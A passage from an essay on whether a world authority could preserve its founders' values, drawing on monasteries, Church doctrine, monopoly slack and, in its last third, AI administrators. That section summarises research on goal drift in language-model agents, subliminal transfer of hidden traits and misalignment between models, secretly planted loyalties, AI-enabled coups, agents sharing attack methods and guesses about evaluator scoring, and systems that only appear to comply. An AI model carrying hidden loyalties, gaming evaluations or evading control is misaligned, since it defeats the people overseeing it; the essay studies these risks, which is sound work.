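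They credit the monks' own motivation and the abbeys' internal controls. Under the sixth-century Rule of St Benedict, monks elect their abbot, who must consult them on important matters. A newcomer spends about a year on probation before taking vows, so the community can turn away people who want only a comfortable life. In terms of the Price equation, probation selects recruits for the founders' values, and the daily routine makes later changes of mind less likely. Visitors from other houses also helped by inspecting the abbeys.

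A long-lived abbey wasn't necessarily faithful to its Rule. It could neglect the Rule for a century without closing, and some monks thought many abbeys did. In 1098 a group left the abbey of Molesme to follow the Rule more strictly, and their new house at Cîteaux became the mother house of the Cistercian order. Governments also closed many German abbeys around 1803, including some that might later have failed by themselves. Rost and colleagues add that monastic government has its own dangers, such as groupthink and dictatorship, and depends on members who commit themselves for life.

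### Pressure from outside

The four doctrinal changes all followed changes outside the Church. France legalised interest in 1789, four decades before Pius VIII's reply. Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s, and the United States abolished it in 1865. Leo XIII addressed his condemnation of slavery to the bishops of Brazil, which was about to become the last country in the Americas to abolish it. By 1965 many Catholics had lived for generations under governments that protected religious freedom. More than 100 countries had abolished the death penalty by the time Francis ruled it out.

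This needn't embarrass Catholics. Newman, in his third note, treats the ability to absorb outside ideas as a sign of life, and in his November speech Leo quoted John Paul II's remark that the Church has received from history as well as given to it. But if medieval popes had governed the whole world and enforced their teaching successfully, the Church would have had no French law, no independent abolitionist governments and no American constitution to learn from. It might have kept its old doctrines much longer, including its permission for slavery.

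Rivals and dissenters also forced the Church to reform itself. The eastern churches broke with Rome in the eleventh century, and from 1517 the Church lost much of northern Europe to the Reformation. The Council of Trent, which met in response, required bishops to live in their dioceses and to found seminaries to train priests. These reforms probably helped the Church pass on its teaching for centuries.

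Ordinary Catholics can now leave as well, which gives popes a reason to listen. According to Magyar Kurír's *Leó pápa a konzisztóriumi nyitóbeszédében*, Leo told his cardinals in 2026 that he wanted to know how local churches were receiving his encyclical. Departures also make the remaining members more orthodox on average if the people who reject a doctrine are the most likely to leave, even if nobody changes their mind. A central authority over the whole world couldn't preserve its doctrine this way, because it would have to keep its dissenters.

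The Church is also a biased example, because people study it as a model of endurance only after it has endured. Many other religious bodies with scriptures, hierarchies and rules against heresy have disappeared. Manichaeism had all three and spread from the Roman Empire to China, but died out. The abbey study by Rost and colleagues partly avoids this bias by including every Benedictine abbey that ever existed in its three regions, but nobody has a comparable list of all the churches that tried to keep their teaching fixed.

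## What do firms without competitors show about decay?

Researchers can compare only a few ruling parties and churches, but they have financial accounts for many thousands of firms. Some of these firms went decades without a serious competitor, and economists have measured how their costs changed when one arrived.

### Slack and the ordinary cost of monopoly

Economists traditionally blamed monopolies for high prices rather than high costs. When a monopolist charges more, customers buy less, and some people go without goods they valued at more than the cost of making them. This theory assumes that the monopolist still produces as cheaply as it can. Leibenstein doubted that assumption in *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"* (1966). He used the term X-inefficiency for costs that stay above the attainable minimum because an organisation lacks pressure to reduce them.

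Suppose a competitive industry sells 100 units at a price of 100, which just covers its costs. A monopoly takes over and raises the price by 20 per cent, and sales fall by 30 per cent. The last row of the table shows the same monopoly after it has also let its costs rise by 10 per cent.

| | Price | Units sold | Cost per unit | Profit | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
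| Monopoly with the lowest possible costs | 120 | 70 | 100 | 1,400 | 300 |
| Monopoly with slack | 120 | 70 | 110 | 700 | 1,000 |

The loss of 300 comes from the 30 units that customers no longer buy, which were worth an average of 10 more to them than they cost to make. The loss is 3 per cent of competitive sales, or 1.5 per cent of national output if half the economy consists of such monopolies. Leibenstein got the same figure from these assumptions, which he considered extreme. He cites one estimate for the United States of only 0.07 per cent. Slack adds 700 to the loss because it raises the cost of every unit the monopoly makes.

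His evidence that slack is common came mostly from factory visits. The International Labour Organization had sent experts to firms in seven countries, where they rearranged machines and changed work methods. They often cut unit costs by more than 25 per cent, apparently without new capital. Two oil refineries in Egypt stood less than half a mile apart, and for years one had nearly twice the labour productivity of the other. New managers then began to close the gap without replacing the workers.

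Leibenstein admitted that these firms might not be typical. Many presumably had competitors, so they are better evidence that slack exists than that monopoly causes it.

### Leisure or waste?

The economist John Hicks suggested a reason for slack in 1935, when he wrote that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life". A manager with no rivals can put off an unpleasant reorganisation and still make money.

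George Stigler objected in *The Xistence of X-Efficiency* (1976) that a quiet life is worth something. Workers who speed up to produce more give up rest or comfort, which the accounts don't record. In his view, they have exchanged one kind of output for another, which is not an increase in efficiency. The economist Roger Frantz wrote in a letter about Perelman's *Retrospectives* (2011) that Leibenstein never published original empirical studies of X-inefficiency, and that Stigler never presented evidence against it.

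Stigler's objection matters here because some authorities, such as Bostrom's singleton, would protect leisure on purpose. Measured by output per person, the singleton would have enormous slack compared with an all-work society, but its founders would consider this a success. Low output is therefore a sign of decay only if nobody gets anything they value in exchange.

### Iron ore after the Brazilians arrived

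The best evidence comes from the iron ore mines around the Great Lakes. *What Determines Productivity* (Schmitz 2005) explains that these mines were the only suppliers to the region's steel mills for almost a century, because ore is so heavy and cheap that foreign producers couldn't afford to ship it there. Even in 1994, shipping a ton from Brazil to Chicago cost about $24, compared with $6.50 to Europe.

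Steel production then collapsed in the United States and Europe between 1979 and 1982. The price of Brazilian ore in Europe fell by more than 25 per cent over the next two years, and Brazilian producers began offering ore in Chicago and Cleveland for $12 to $15 a ton less than the local price. Because the Great Lakes mines had done nothing to cause these changes, the episode is close to an experiment.

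Labour productivity in the American mines hardly changed in the 1970s, then doubled between 1980 and 1987. It also doubled in Canada, where output per unit of materials rose by up to 60 per cent. Schmitz found no major new technology and little change in workers' skills, and investment was unusually low.

Unions and managers loosened the rules about who could do which job. Before the crisis, machine operators weren't allowed to make simple repairs, so they stopped and waited for a repair worker. There were nearly 30 kinds of repair worker, each with its own tasks. At the end of a shift, a truck might stand idle while a van took its driver back to a fixed point and brought out the next one. After the change, the largest mine in Minnesota reduced repair staff from about half of its workforce to a quarter. It returned to its old output with half as many workers.

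Schmitz uses the idle machines to answer objections like Stigler's. Workers might have valued the free time, but they gained nothing from leaving an expensive machine switched off, or from keeping a furnace at 3,000 degrees Fahrenheit while it produced no pellets. Some of the loss was therefore waste. But workers also lost things they valued when the old arrangement ended, including jobs and part of their wages. In *Mining Surplus*, Greenwood and Weiss (2013) describe how firms and unions had divided the surplus under that arrangement. The doubling of labour productivity therefore overstates how much better off people were overall.

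No single company had ever owned all the mines, and Minnesota had eight of them in 1980. But they all dealt with the same union and the same local towns, which taxed every ton. Inland Steel opened a new mine in the late 1970s under essentially the same union contract and taxes as everyone else. Similarly, an authority that splits a ministry into eight competing offices might gain little if all eight have to follow the same rules.

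### Managers safe from takeover

Managers can also be secure in their jobs within a competitive industry. If a company is badly run, its share price falls, and a raider may buy it and replace the managers. From 1985, 30 American states passed "business combination" laws, which made such takeovers harder by delaying mergers and large asset sales for three to five years unless the company's board had agreed beforehand.

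In *Enjoying the Quiet Life* (2003), Bertrand and Mullainathan used the fact that state anti-takeover laws apply where a company is legally registered, which is often not where its factories are. Two factories in New York might face the same local economy, though only one belongs to a company registered in Delaware. Any new difference between them after Delaware passed its law in 1988 could be an effect of the law. The study covers thousands of factories between 1976 and 1995.

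After the laws passed, protected companies paid production workers about 1 per cent more and white-collar workers about 4 per cent more. Each year they closed or sold about 7 per cent of their factories instead of 9, and built or bought about 4.5 per cent instead of 6.5. Their factories fell by just over one percentile in their industry's productivity ranking. The companies didn't grow overall, although employment in their offices did. Bertrand and Mullainathan conclude that most managers, once secure, prefer Hicks's quiet life to building an empire.

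If this is right, a secure ruler might leave things as they are more often than he pursues new ambitions. But the study has serious problems. Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, note that the effect of one law depends on a company's other defences and on court decisions. An earlier version, *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments*, explains that 38 states had even stronger laws until the Supreme Court struck one of them down in 1982. Companies therefore had some of their strongest protection during many of the years counted as unprotected.

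Some companies had also lobbied for the laws. Lawyers knew Arizona's as the "Greyhound Bill" because executives of the bus company had practically written it. Karpoff and Wittry re-examined seven company-level outcomes from this literature, such as profits and debt. After they allowed for the legal background, the laws no longer had a statistically significant effect on four of the seven. For five outcomes, the effect appeared mainly among companies that had lobbied, and those companies might have been changing anyway.

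A more basic criticism is that the laws may have added almost no protection. Boards could already use a "poison pill", which makes a takeover ruinously expensive by giving every shareholder except the raider the right to more shares. Catan and Kahan argue in *The Law and Finance of Anti-Takeover Statutes* (2014) that the flaws in these studies cast doubt on much of what researchers believe about takeover threats.

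The usual statistical method is also flawed because it compares newly protected companies with all the others, including those protected years earlier. If a law's effects build up slowly, the companies protected earlier are still changing, so they make a poor baseline. *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much* (Baker, 2023) used methods that avoid this problem and found little evidence of any reliable effect.

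That result doesn't show that secure managers behave like insecure ones. If poison pills already protected every manager, the laws didn't change anyone's security, so studying the laws can't show its effects. The iron ore study is much stronger evidence because the mines were clearly safe before 1980 and in danger afterwards.

### Rivalry inside one health service

English public hospitals resemble a ruling authority more closely, because the central government decides which ones open and close. Nicholas Bloom, Carol Propper, Stephan Seiler and John Van Reenen studied them in *The Impact of Competition on Management Quality* (2015). Patients could choose their hospital, and funding went to the one they chose, so a hospital with others nearby had to compete.

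Governments avoid closing hospitals where the next election will be close, since angry voters might cost them the seat. Such areas end up with more hospitals for reasons unrelated to how good the managers are. Bloom and colleagues used this pattern to study competition, because cities differ from the countryside in too many ways for a direct comparison of crowded and isolated hospitals to be reliable. They interviewed managers at about 100 hospitals and scored how well the managers set targets, tracked results and dealt with poor performance. An additional rival nearby raised the score by about 0.4 standard deviations, and more emergency heart-attack patients survived.

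Because all these hospitals belonged to the same National Health Service, the result suggests that a central authority without outside rivals can still create useful competition among its own parts. But the same study shows politicians deciding which hospitals survive based on the votes at stake. That happened to increase competition here, though elsewhere it might protect a badly run office.

### Do weak firms die, or do survivors change?

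Competition could raise average productivity by driving out bad firms or by making the survivors work better. An authority could imitate the pressure on survivors with bonuses, inspections and dismissals. Driving out bad performers is harder to imitate, because when only one government exists, no better-run government can take its place.

This is the Price equation's distinction between growth of the better groups and change inside each group. In Schmitz's similar calculation for the Minnesota mines, closing the less productive mines never accounted for more than 7 per cent of the industry's gains. Change inside individual mines always accounted for at least 73 per cent, and for more than 90 per cent from 1990 onwards.

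Ready-mix concrete is another good test because it hardens in the truck, so plants can sell only to nearby customers. The United States has hundreds of separate local markets, some with many plants and some with few. In 2004 the economist Chad Syverson found that plants in denser markets were more productive on average, and fewer of them were very unproductive. We would expect this pattern if competition had driven the least productive plants out of business.

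Matthew Backus returned to the industry in *Why Is Productivity Correlated with Competition?* (2020) and concluded instead that competition raised productivity at the plants themselves. He estimated which plants would have closed, checked whether customers moved to the more productive ones faster in competitive markets, and tested whether competition mainly removed the bottom of the productivity range, as it should if weak plants were closing. He found no evidence that competition worked by closing weak plants or moving customers to better ones. Competition may have improved management, but a plant with many neighbours can also specialise, which could raise its productivity without any change in slack.

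These results suggest that an authority could reproduce much of the benefit of competition through incentives. But the mines changed their rules because of the threat of permanent closure. All of Minnesota's mines shut for a time in the early 1980s, and two of the eight closed for years. Over the decade, labour productivity rose by 103 per cent in American iron ore but only 63 per cent in American steel, although steel had much more new technology. Schmitz notes that steel was also in deep trouble, but nobody doubted that some of the industry would survive. So actual closures contributed little to the gains, but the threat of closing for good may have been essential.

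The threat of competition may be enough to raise a monopoly's productivity, even before rivals arrive. Benjamin Bridgman, Victor Gomes and Arilton Teixeira found in *Threatening to Increase Productivity* (2011) that productivity at Petrobras, Brazil's state oil company, grew much faster after the country ended the company's legal monopoly in the 1990s, while it was still by far the dominant producer. A central authority can threaten a department with competition, but by definition it prevents anyone from threatening the authority in the same way.

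One mine in Australia improved without any such danger. Australian mines weren't in crisis in the 1980s, but in July 1986 new owners at Robe River abruptly imposed new work rules, despite resistance from the unions and the regional government. Labour productivity tripled. Determined leadership can sometimes substitute for competition, although here it came from outside. The founders of an authority would have to hope that its succession system occasionally produced such leaders.

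### A lower level or a continuing decline?

An institution that loses half its productivity and then stops declining is much less worrying over the long run than one that keeps getting worse. At a decline of only 1 per cent a year, productivity halves in 69 years and falls to 13 per cent of its original level after two centuries.

The iron ore mines look more like the first case. After about ninety years of shelter from competition, their workers were producing roughly half of what they could. Productivity showed little trend in the 1970s, so it wasn't collapsing, but this doesn't rule out a slow decline. If restrictive rules had accumulated steadily over the ninety years, they would have reduced productivity by about 0.8 per cent a year, and modest technical progress could have hidden that.

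Something similar seems to have happened at factories that the International Labour Organization's experts had improved in India and Pakistan. According to Leibenstein, when members of the missions returned a year or more later, some of the factories had gone back to their old methods. He doesn't report that they became worse than before. Managers seem to have settled back into the old methods because they no longer felt enough pressure to improve, but they would probably have noticed if things got much worse.

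Even if the takeover study's results are right, they can't show whether productivity kept falling. The fall was larger two or more years after a law than in the first year, but Bertrand and Mullainathan group all the later years together, so a fall that stopped after three years would look the same as one that continued.

Slack should have a limit, because a monopoly that has wasted all its surplus profit starts to lose money. In the earlier example, the monopoly's costs can rise from 100 to 120 before it makes a loss. A government that can raise taxes has a less definite limit, because it can go on wasting money until people can't or won't pay.

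### Do firms age?

If organisations decay with age, old firms should fail more often than young ones. Madeleine Daepp, Marcus Hamilton, Geoffrey West and Luís Bettencourt tested this in *The mortality of companies* (2015), using more than 25,000 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They found that a company's risk of disappearing hardly depended on how long it had been listed. About half disappeared within a decade, whatever their industry, and at that rate only one in a thousand would last a century.

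This level average doesn't rule out ageing. Each company's risk of ending could rise with age while the average stayed level, because the sturdier companies make up more and more of the survivors. The same caveat applies to states, although the average risk for premodern states did rise over their first two centuries.

Many of the firms also disappeared through mergers or takeovers, and some of those firms were healthy. If a competitor buys a firm at a high price, the firm's disappearance doesn't show that it declined with age.

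Other studies have mixed findings. In *Who Creates Jobs?* (2013), John Haltiwanger, Ron Jarmin and Javier Miranda found that young American firms failed more often than old ones, but the young firms that survived grew faster. David Barron, Elizabeth West and Michael Hannan (1994) followed New York City's credit unions from 1914 to 1990 and found that older ones were more likely to fail than younger ones of the same size. Claudio Loderer, René Stulz and Urs Waelchli (2017) found that as listed companies age, their stock-market value tends to fall relative to their assets. They suggest that companies become so well organised for their existing business that they struggle to take up new opportunities.

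Hanson uses the ageing of firms to argue that a world government would rot. But nearly all the firms in studies of firm ageing had competitors, so a lack of rivals can't be the main reason they aged. Some became less adaptable under constant competitive pressure. The studies also can't show how long a firm would last if nobody could replace it.

### From firms to rulers

All this evidence depends on having something to measure. Anyone could count the tons of ore a mine produced per hour and compare the ore's price with that of Brazilian ore. No similar figure exists for how faithfully officials protect leisure or tell the truth, so an authority would have trouble rewarding them for doing either.

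A central authority could reward whatever it can measure, but that might make matters worse. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong rewards for the measurable part of a job draw effort away from the rest. Officials can also falsify the measure. When the English health service told ambulances to reach the most urgent cases within eight minutes, Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood (2006) found that some ambulance services reported a suspicious number of arrivals just under the limit.

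Even the most sheltered firm faces pressures that a world authority wouldn't. Lenders can refuse it money, workers can leave for other employers, and people it has cheated can sue. The Great Lakes mines mostly belonged to steel companies that had competitors of their own. These pressures didn't keep the mines efficient, but they may have stopped them from getting worse. A world authority would control the courts and set its own taxes, and its subjects would have nowhere else to go. Evidence from firms therefore probably understates how much slack such an authority could accumulate.

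However, an authority can have slack without its values changing. It might employ twice as many tax inspectors as it needs and still spend the revenue as its founders intended. Slack becomes dangerous when it leaves the authority too poor to do its job, as may have happened to the late Qing state, or when the people who benefit from it become strong enough to block reform.

The mines suggest how hard such reform can be. The groups involved could all have gained together from abolishing the old work rules decades earlier, since idle machines earned nothing. Schmitz's possible explanations for why they didn't are that they disagreed about how to divide the gains and that each doubted the others would keep their promises. The towns, for example, might have raised their taxes as soon as the mines became more profitable. These groups had contracts, arbitrators and independent courts to help them.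 Officials seeking a similar bargain with an authority that controlled the courts would have less reason to trust it.

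## Would AI administrators keep their values better than human officials?

Human officials block reform partly because they have salaries, careers and families to protect. An AI administrator need not have any of these. Its designers could also copy it exactly, test it thousands of times and restore an earlier version if its values changed. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that an institution run by such systems could keep almost any set of values for millions of years.

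### The case for stability

The argument assumes AI that can do every job at least as well and as cheaply as a person. It starts from the fact that a computer can store several copies of a record, compare them regularly and correct any copy that disagrees with the majority. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of having a particular digit wrong at the time of a check, the majority of three copies is wrong about once in 3,400 checks, and the majority of nine is wrong about once in 80 million. Keeping copies on different continents also protects the record against fires and earthquakes. Human officials have no comparably reliable way to correct mistakes in the values they pass on.

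A written constitution can last for centuries, but its readers may come to disagree about what it means. Forethought therefore suggests storing a mind that can interpret the founders' goal. This could be an emulation of a founder's brain, or an AI system that had spent a long time discussing hard cases with the founders. Suppose the founders taxed non-stop work to protect leisure, and two centuries later someone invents a drug that makes work feel like play. The institution could start up the stored mind, explain the drug, ask whether the tax should still apply, and then return the mind to its original state.

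The systems that do everyday work would have to learn more than the judge, so they would need other safeguards. The institution could reset them to a tested state after each short task. Where a job requires long experience, such as research, copies that had learned much less could check the work and veto anything dangerous. Several copies with slightly different histories could vote independently on the same question, with the majority deciding. Testers could put a system through simulated crises and examine its internal computations for signs of disloyalty, which nobody can do with a human general.

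### Why exact copies can still change

Error correction ensures that a program runs as written, but the program may still reach different judgements after learning something new. Human values seem to be mixed up with habits, intuitions and beliefs about the world, and Forethought accepts that the same may be true of AI systems. Goals also depend on concepts that can shift. An administrator with the goal of protecting leisure might learn so much about the brain that "leisure" no longer refers to any one thing, and the original goal wouldn't determine what to protect instead.

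Resetting the judge is only a partial safeguard, because the judge has to learn about the modern world before ruling on it, and whoever writes the briefing can influence the ruling. Forethought proposes starting many copies and giving each the evidence in a different order. If their verdicts depend on the order, something has gone wrong. Another check is to summarise an experienced system's reasoning for a less experienced copy, which may notice that the reasoning breaks a rule the founders never wanted broken. But that copy might also reject a good reason for change because it hasn't learned enough to understand it. Forethought acknowledges that these methods can suppress reasoned revision as well as drift.

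Majority votes remove only independent errors. If a bad argument misleads one copy, it will probably mislead the others too, so nine copies may be no safer than one. Testing can also miss a disloyal system that behaves well until it meets an input its testers can't produce, such as the factors of an enormous number that nobody has managed to factorise. Forethought proposes extra supervision whenever such an unusual input appears, and better tools for reading what happens inside the system.

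Forethought thinks the arguments about storage and defeating outside challengers are solid. It is less certain that designers could give AI systems the intended values and keep those values from drifting. It knows of no credible objection to total stability, but it can't rule out every source of drift. It still thinks it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate drift in practice, partly because the institution could halt philosophy or technology as a last resort.

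AI developers can't yet reliably give systems the intended values. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. The tests worked, but finding a fault before release is easier than building a system without one.

Even an AI system that started with the right values could drift from them if it ran for a long time, trained its successor, or dealt with other systems, or if people changed its instructions.

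### Long operation

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues had four language models manage a simulated investment fund. They instructed each model either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. They then pressured it towards the opposite goal with invented emails and news stories, none of which contained an order to switch. The drift score compares a model's purchases under this pressure with its purchases without it. A model that puts 80 per cent of its budget into stocks that suit its assigned goal without pressure, and 60 per cent under pressure, scores 0.2.

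When the instructions simply stated that the goal was profit, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, compared with 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions. Telling the models that this was their only goal nearly eliminated the drift.

In a harder test, the models were told to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of profit-seeking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right stocks after 64. The models were generally worse at selling unsuitable stocks they already held than at buying suitable ones. An AI administrator with the same weakness might apply a new policy to new cases and leave old arrangements in place.

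Imitation of earlier behavior seems to explain this drift better than the length of the task. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking rounds with an equally long but meaningless message, most drift scores were much lower. When they filled the record with examples of the model replying in gibberish, drift increased with the number of examples. They call this evidence only suggestive, since most of the correlations were not statistically significant. But the pattern resembles a familiar problem among human officials, who may approve an exception out of habit after approving many others.

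In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. Under pressure alone, every model except GPT-4o mini kept to its goal for 30 rounds, apart from minor fluctuations. Then they had the newer models take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had steered away from its goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and usually made it worse. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the tests. So a system that would have kept its goal on its own may still continue its predecessor's drift. Erasing the predecessor's record would prevent this, but the successor might need that record to do the job.

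Some models also kept pursuing old goals when they should have changed. After 15 rounds, Menon and colleagues rewrote the instructions to reverse the goal, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old one. Founders would welcome this persistence if a usurper had rewritten the instructions, but not if a legitimate parliament had.

These experiments tested goals given in written instructions, so they don't show how well a system keeps values it acquired in training. The longest runs covered only about as much text as a novel, while an administrator would have to work for years. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer systems may well do better.

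A system that holds on to old values could also slow change in the values of the people it serves. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a society in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each assistant gradually learns its user's values and pulls the user towards what it has learned so far.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that circumstances change by one unit a year, and that people left to themselves close half the gap each year between their values and the ones that would suit the new circumstances. They stay two units behind. Suppose they then get assistants that each year correct only a tenth of the error in their picture of the user, while pulling the user halfway back towards that picture. People then fall 12 units behind. If the assistants learned five times as fast, people would be only four units behind. An authority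 could therefore preserve its founders' values among its subjects partly by making it harder for those subjects to learn from experience.

### Training successors

An authority's AI systems would also change from one version to the next, and AI companies already use their current models to help build new ones. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. As the share grows, a fault in one version has more chances to affect the next.

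Some faults may pass to a successor without leaving anything for a reviewer to notice. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described "subliminal learning", in which one model picks up another's trait from data that never mention it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment, in which researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains more than numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. The student sometimes starts to prefer cats.

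*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports the same effect with faithful paraphrases of ordinary sentences, even when their content contradicts the preference. It also notes that in the earlier work, teacher models trained to behave badly in many different ways passed on that behavior through numbers.

Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. Before training, their Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers when asked for its favourite animal. They then trained it on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, with Qwen's standard introductory instruction in place. The figure rose to 50.4 per cent at the best setting when the test also included that instruction, but only to 12.9 per cent when it didn't. When both training and test instead used an instruction that called the model ChatGPT, the figure reached 97.9 per cent. The effect disappeared when they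 adjusted all of the student model's weights instead of using LoRA, a method that uses less computation because it trains only a small set of added weights. Cloud and colleagues also found subliminal learning in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't publish details of the training method its customers use, so it is unclear whether the same explanation applies there.

Removing suspicious examples may not solve the problem. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), a filter discarded between 39 and 84 per cent of what biased teachers produced, but almost nothing from unbiased ones. The pattern of what remains might carry the trait, so an inspector could correctly approve every example and still miss it. The evidence for this explanation is weak so far, because the relevant correlation wasn't statistically significant.

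An AI system can also pass on its faults by grading another. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment spread to a student even when the teacher only scored text the student had written. Under Forethought's proposal that AI systems supervise each other, a supervisor that had drifted could therefore spread its drift through the scores it gave. Copies that have learned very little would be safer graders, but they might not understand the work.

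A trait can also last for many versions. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), researchers passed one harmless trait down a chain of models. A probe that measured the trait inside each model showed a large drop at the first step, then a slow decline over nine more generations. If that decline continued at the same rate, the reading would still be 51 per cent of the original teacher's at generation 30 and 45 per cent at generation 100. The experiment used a single small model and restarted every student from the same base, so the numbers may not apply elsewhere. But they suggest an unwanted trait could long outlast the version it came from.

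An authority could avoid such chains by training each new version directly from the founders' stored judge instead of from the previous version. This would get harder as the new systems became more capable, because the judge would eventually be unable to assess whether they had learned what the founders intended.

### Many agents together

Selection can also act among AI systems if success lets some of them spread at the expense of others. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) simulated 100 farms, each run by a language model with its own short written constitution. Half grew barley and half grew hops, so each needed a partner of the other kind to make beer. A farm gave some of its beer to humans and invested the rest in expansion. In each of 100 rounds, 40 farms died, and farms that had invested more were more likely to replace them with copies of themselves. The farms also revised their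 constitutions to record what they had learned.

Chassang tried four starting constitutions, with ten runs of each. All four constitutions required the farms to return at least half of their beer to humans, though the last included some exceptions.

| Rule about trading partners | Share of beer that went to humans | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|
| Trade with anyone | 13.9% | 99% |
| Refuse partners who don't share | 21.6% | 92% |
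| Also refuse partners who aren't selective themselves | 26.7% | 76% |
| The same, but share less with selfish partners and relax the refusals when sharing is rare | 33.0% | 77% |

Sharing declined under all four. Under the first three, humans received only about 6 per cent of the beer in the last 20 rounds.

The third constitution works like an office where people shun bribe-takers and anyone who fails to shun them. Suppose sharers give away half their beer and trade only with each other, and a fraction u of farms is selfish. A sharer finds a willing partner with probability 1 − u and invests half of what it makes, so its growth is proportional to (1 − u)/2. A selfish farm can trade only with other selfish farms, so its growth is proportional to u. The two growth rates are equal when u is one third. Above that tipping point, refusing to trade hurts the sharers more than the selfish farms.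 Chassang proves that if farms rarely switch type, and switch equally often in both directions, the selfish type wins in the long run. With ten farms that share half their beer, sharers would be in control about one five-hundredth of the time.

The fourth constitution does better because its followers sacrifice less when outnumbered, so they can survive until sharing becomes common again. A principled authority might similarly need to let its officials compromise in bad times, although they could easily use this as an excuse.

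The speed of the decline means little, because Chassang chose fast turnover and frequent rewriting to limit the computation the simulation needed. In each round, a farm had a 25 per cent chance of having to rewrite one of its ten possible principles from scratch. Any given principle therefore had a 2.5 per cent chance of being randomly rewritten each round, and from this alone only about 8 per cent of principles would remain unchanged after 100 rounds. The differences between the constitutions are better evidence of selection, since all the farms had the same chance of random rewriting.

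Farms kept refusing many trades even after most of the sharing had stopped. The Soviet party's system of appointments similarly outlasted the doctrine it was supposed to protect.

A central authority could stop this kind of contest by itself choosing which systems to copy, but its judgement could create a different kind of selection. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows in a mathematical model that if humans judge AI systems imperfectly, harsh penalties can favour systems that evade control or only appear to comply. Good behaviour established through restrictions can also fade once the restrictions end unless humans keep rewarding it.

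The authority could instead leave its AI systems to police each other, as Chassang's farms do. They would need to be able to read each other's constitutions. Chassang adds that mutual policing can't work if production is heavily concentrated, and such concentration seems likely under an authority that suppresses rivals.

Ideas can also spread among AI agents without anyone copying the agents. Chassang cites investigators' reports on a 2026 incident in which agents used a shared message board to pass on attack methods and one agent's mistaken belief about how the evaluators would score their task. Resetting each agent wouldn't have helped much if the next ones had read the same board.

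### Who controls the instructions

A ruler who replaced his soldiers and clerks with AI would not have to fear them turning on him, as the janissaries turned on Ottoman sultans, but he would depend on the people who could change the AI systems' instructions or retrain them.

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions early that morning, bypassing its review process. It promised to publish the instructions and monitor the answers around the clock. Users noticed the change quickly because the answers were out of place. A subtler instruction, such as one to rate a faction's candidates slightly higher for every job, might have gone unnoticed for years.

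Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers what could happen if a whole government relied on such systems. Even a dictator today needs soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to take part in a coup. AI systems that replaced them could all obey one person, and this might happen without much planning. For example, an army in a hurry might buy robots that must obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority if they conflict.

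The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might order its systems to make the next generation loyal to him. Each generation would then do the same to the next, until some of these systems were running the army's weapons. The experiments on subliminal learning make it a little more plausible that a hidden loyalty could get past inspectors who only read the training data. But a fondness for wolves is much easier to pass on than a plan for a coup, and Nief and colleagues found that even the fondness for wolves didn't transfer reliably.

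Power can also shift without a coup. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, describes how Tang emperors used palace eunuchs to carry urgent military orders because the regular bureaucracy was slow. The eunuchs gradually gained the authority to decide which reports the emperor saw first, and eventually became more powerful than the chancellor. Niu argues that AI systems that select documents and draft decisions could gain similar influence while a human ruler still signs everything. The people who configured those systems could then steer policy without holding high office.

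AI administrators would therefore probably be less prone than human officials to careerism and random copying errors, but more vulnerable to sudden capture. Forethought recommends independent audits for secret loyalties, AI systems that refuse to help with coups, and military AI from several providers, with no single person able to direct enough of it to seize power. It considers the danger significantly greater if only one project develops the most advanced AI. A central authority would probably want only one such project, since a second could become a rival.

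The methods for keeping values stable would also work for whoever captured the authority. A faction that controlled the stored judge could replace it with one of its own, and error correction would then preserve the faction's values as accurately as it had preserved the founders'. Stalin's colleagues could start to undo his policies once he died, but people living under a captured AI administration might never get that opportunity.

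## What would it take to stop all internal drift, and what would it cost?

Stalin's death is central to Bryan Caplan's account of why totalitarian regimes end. In *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he argues that communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and that reform began later, when conditions were comparatively good. He concludes that the regimes had the means to continue, but new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth.

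### The totalitarian dilemma

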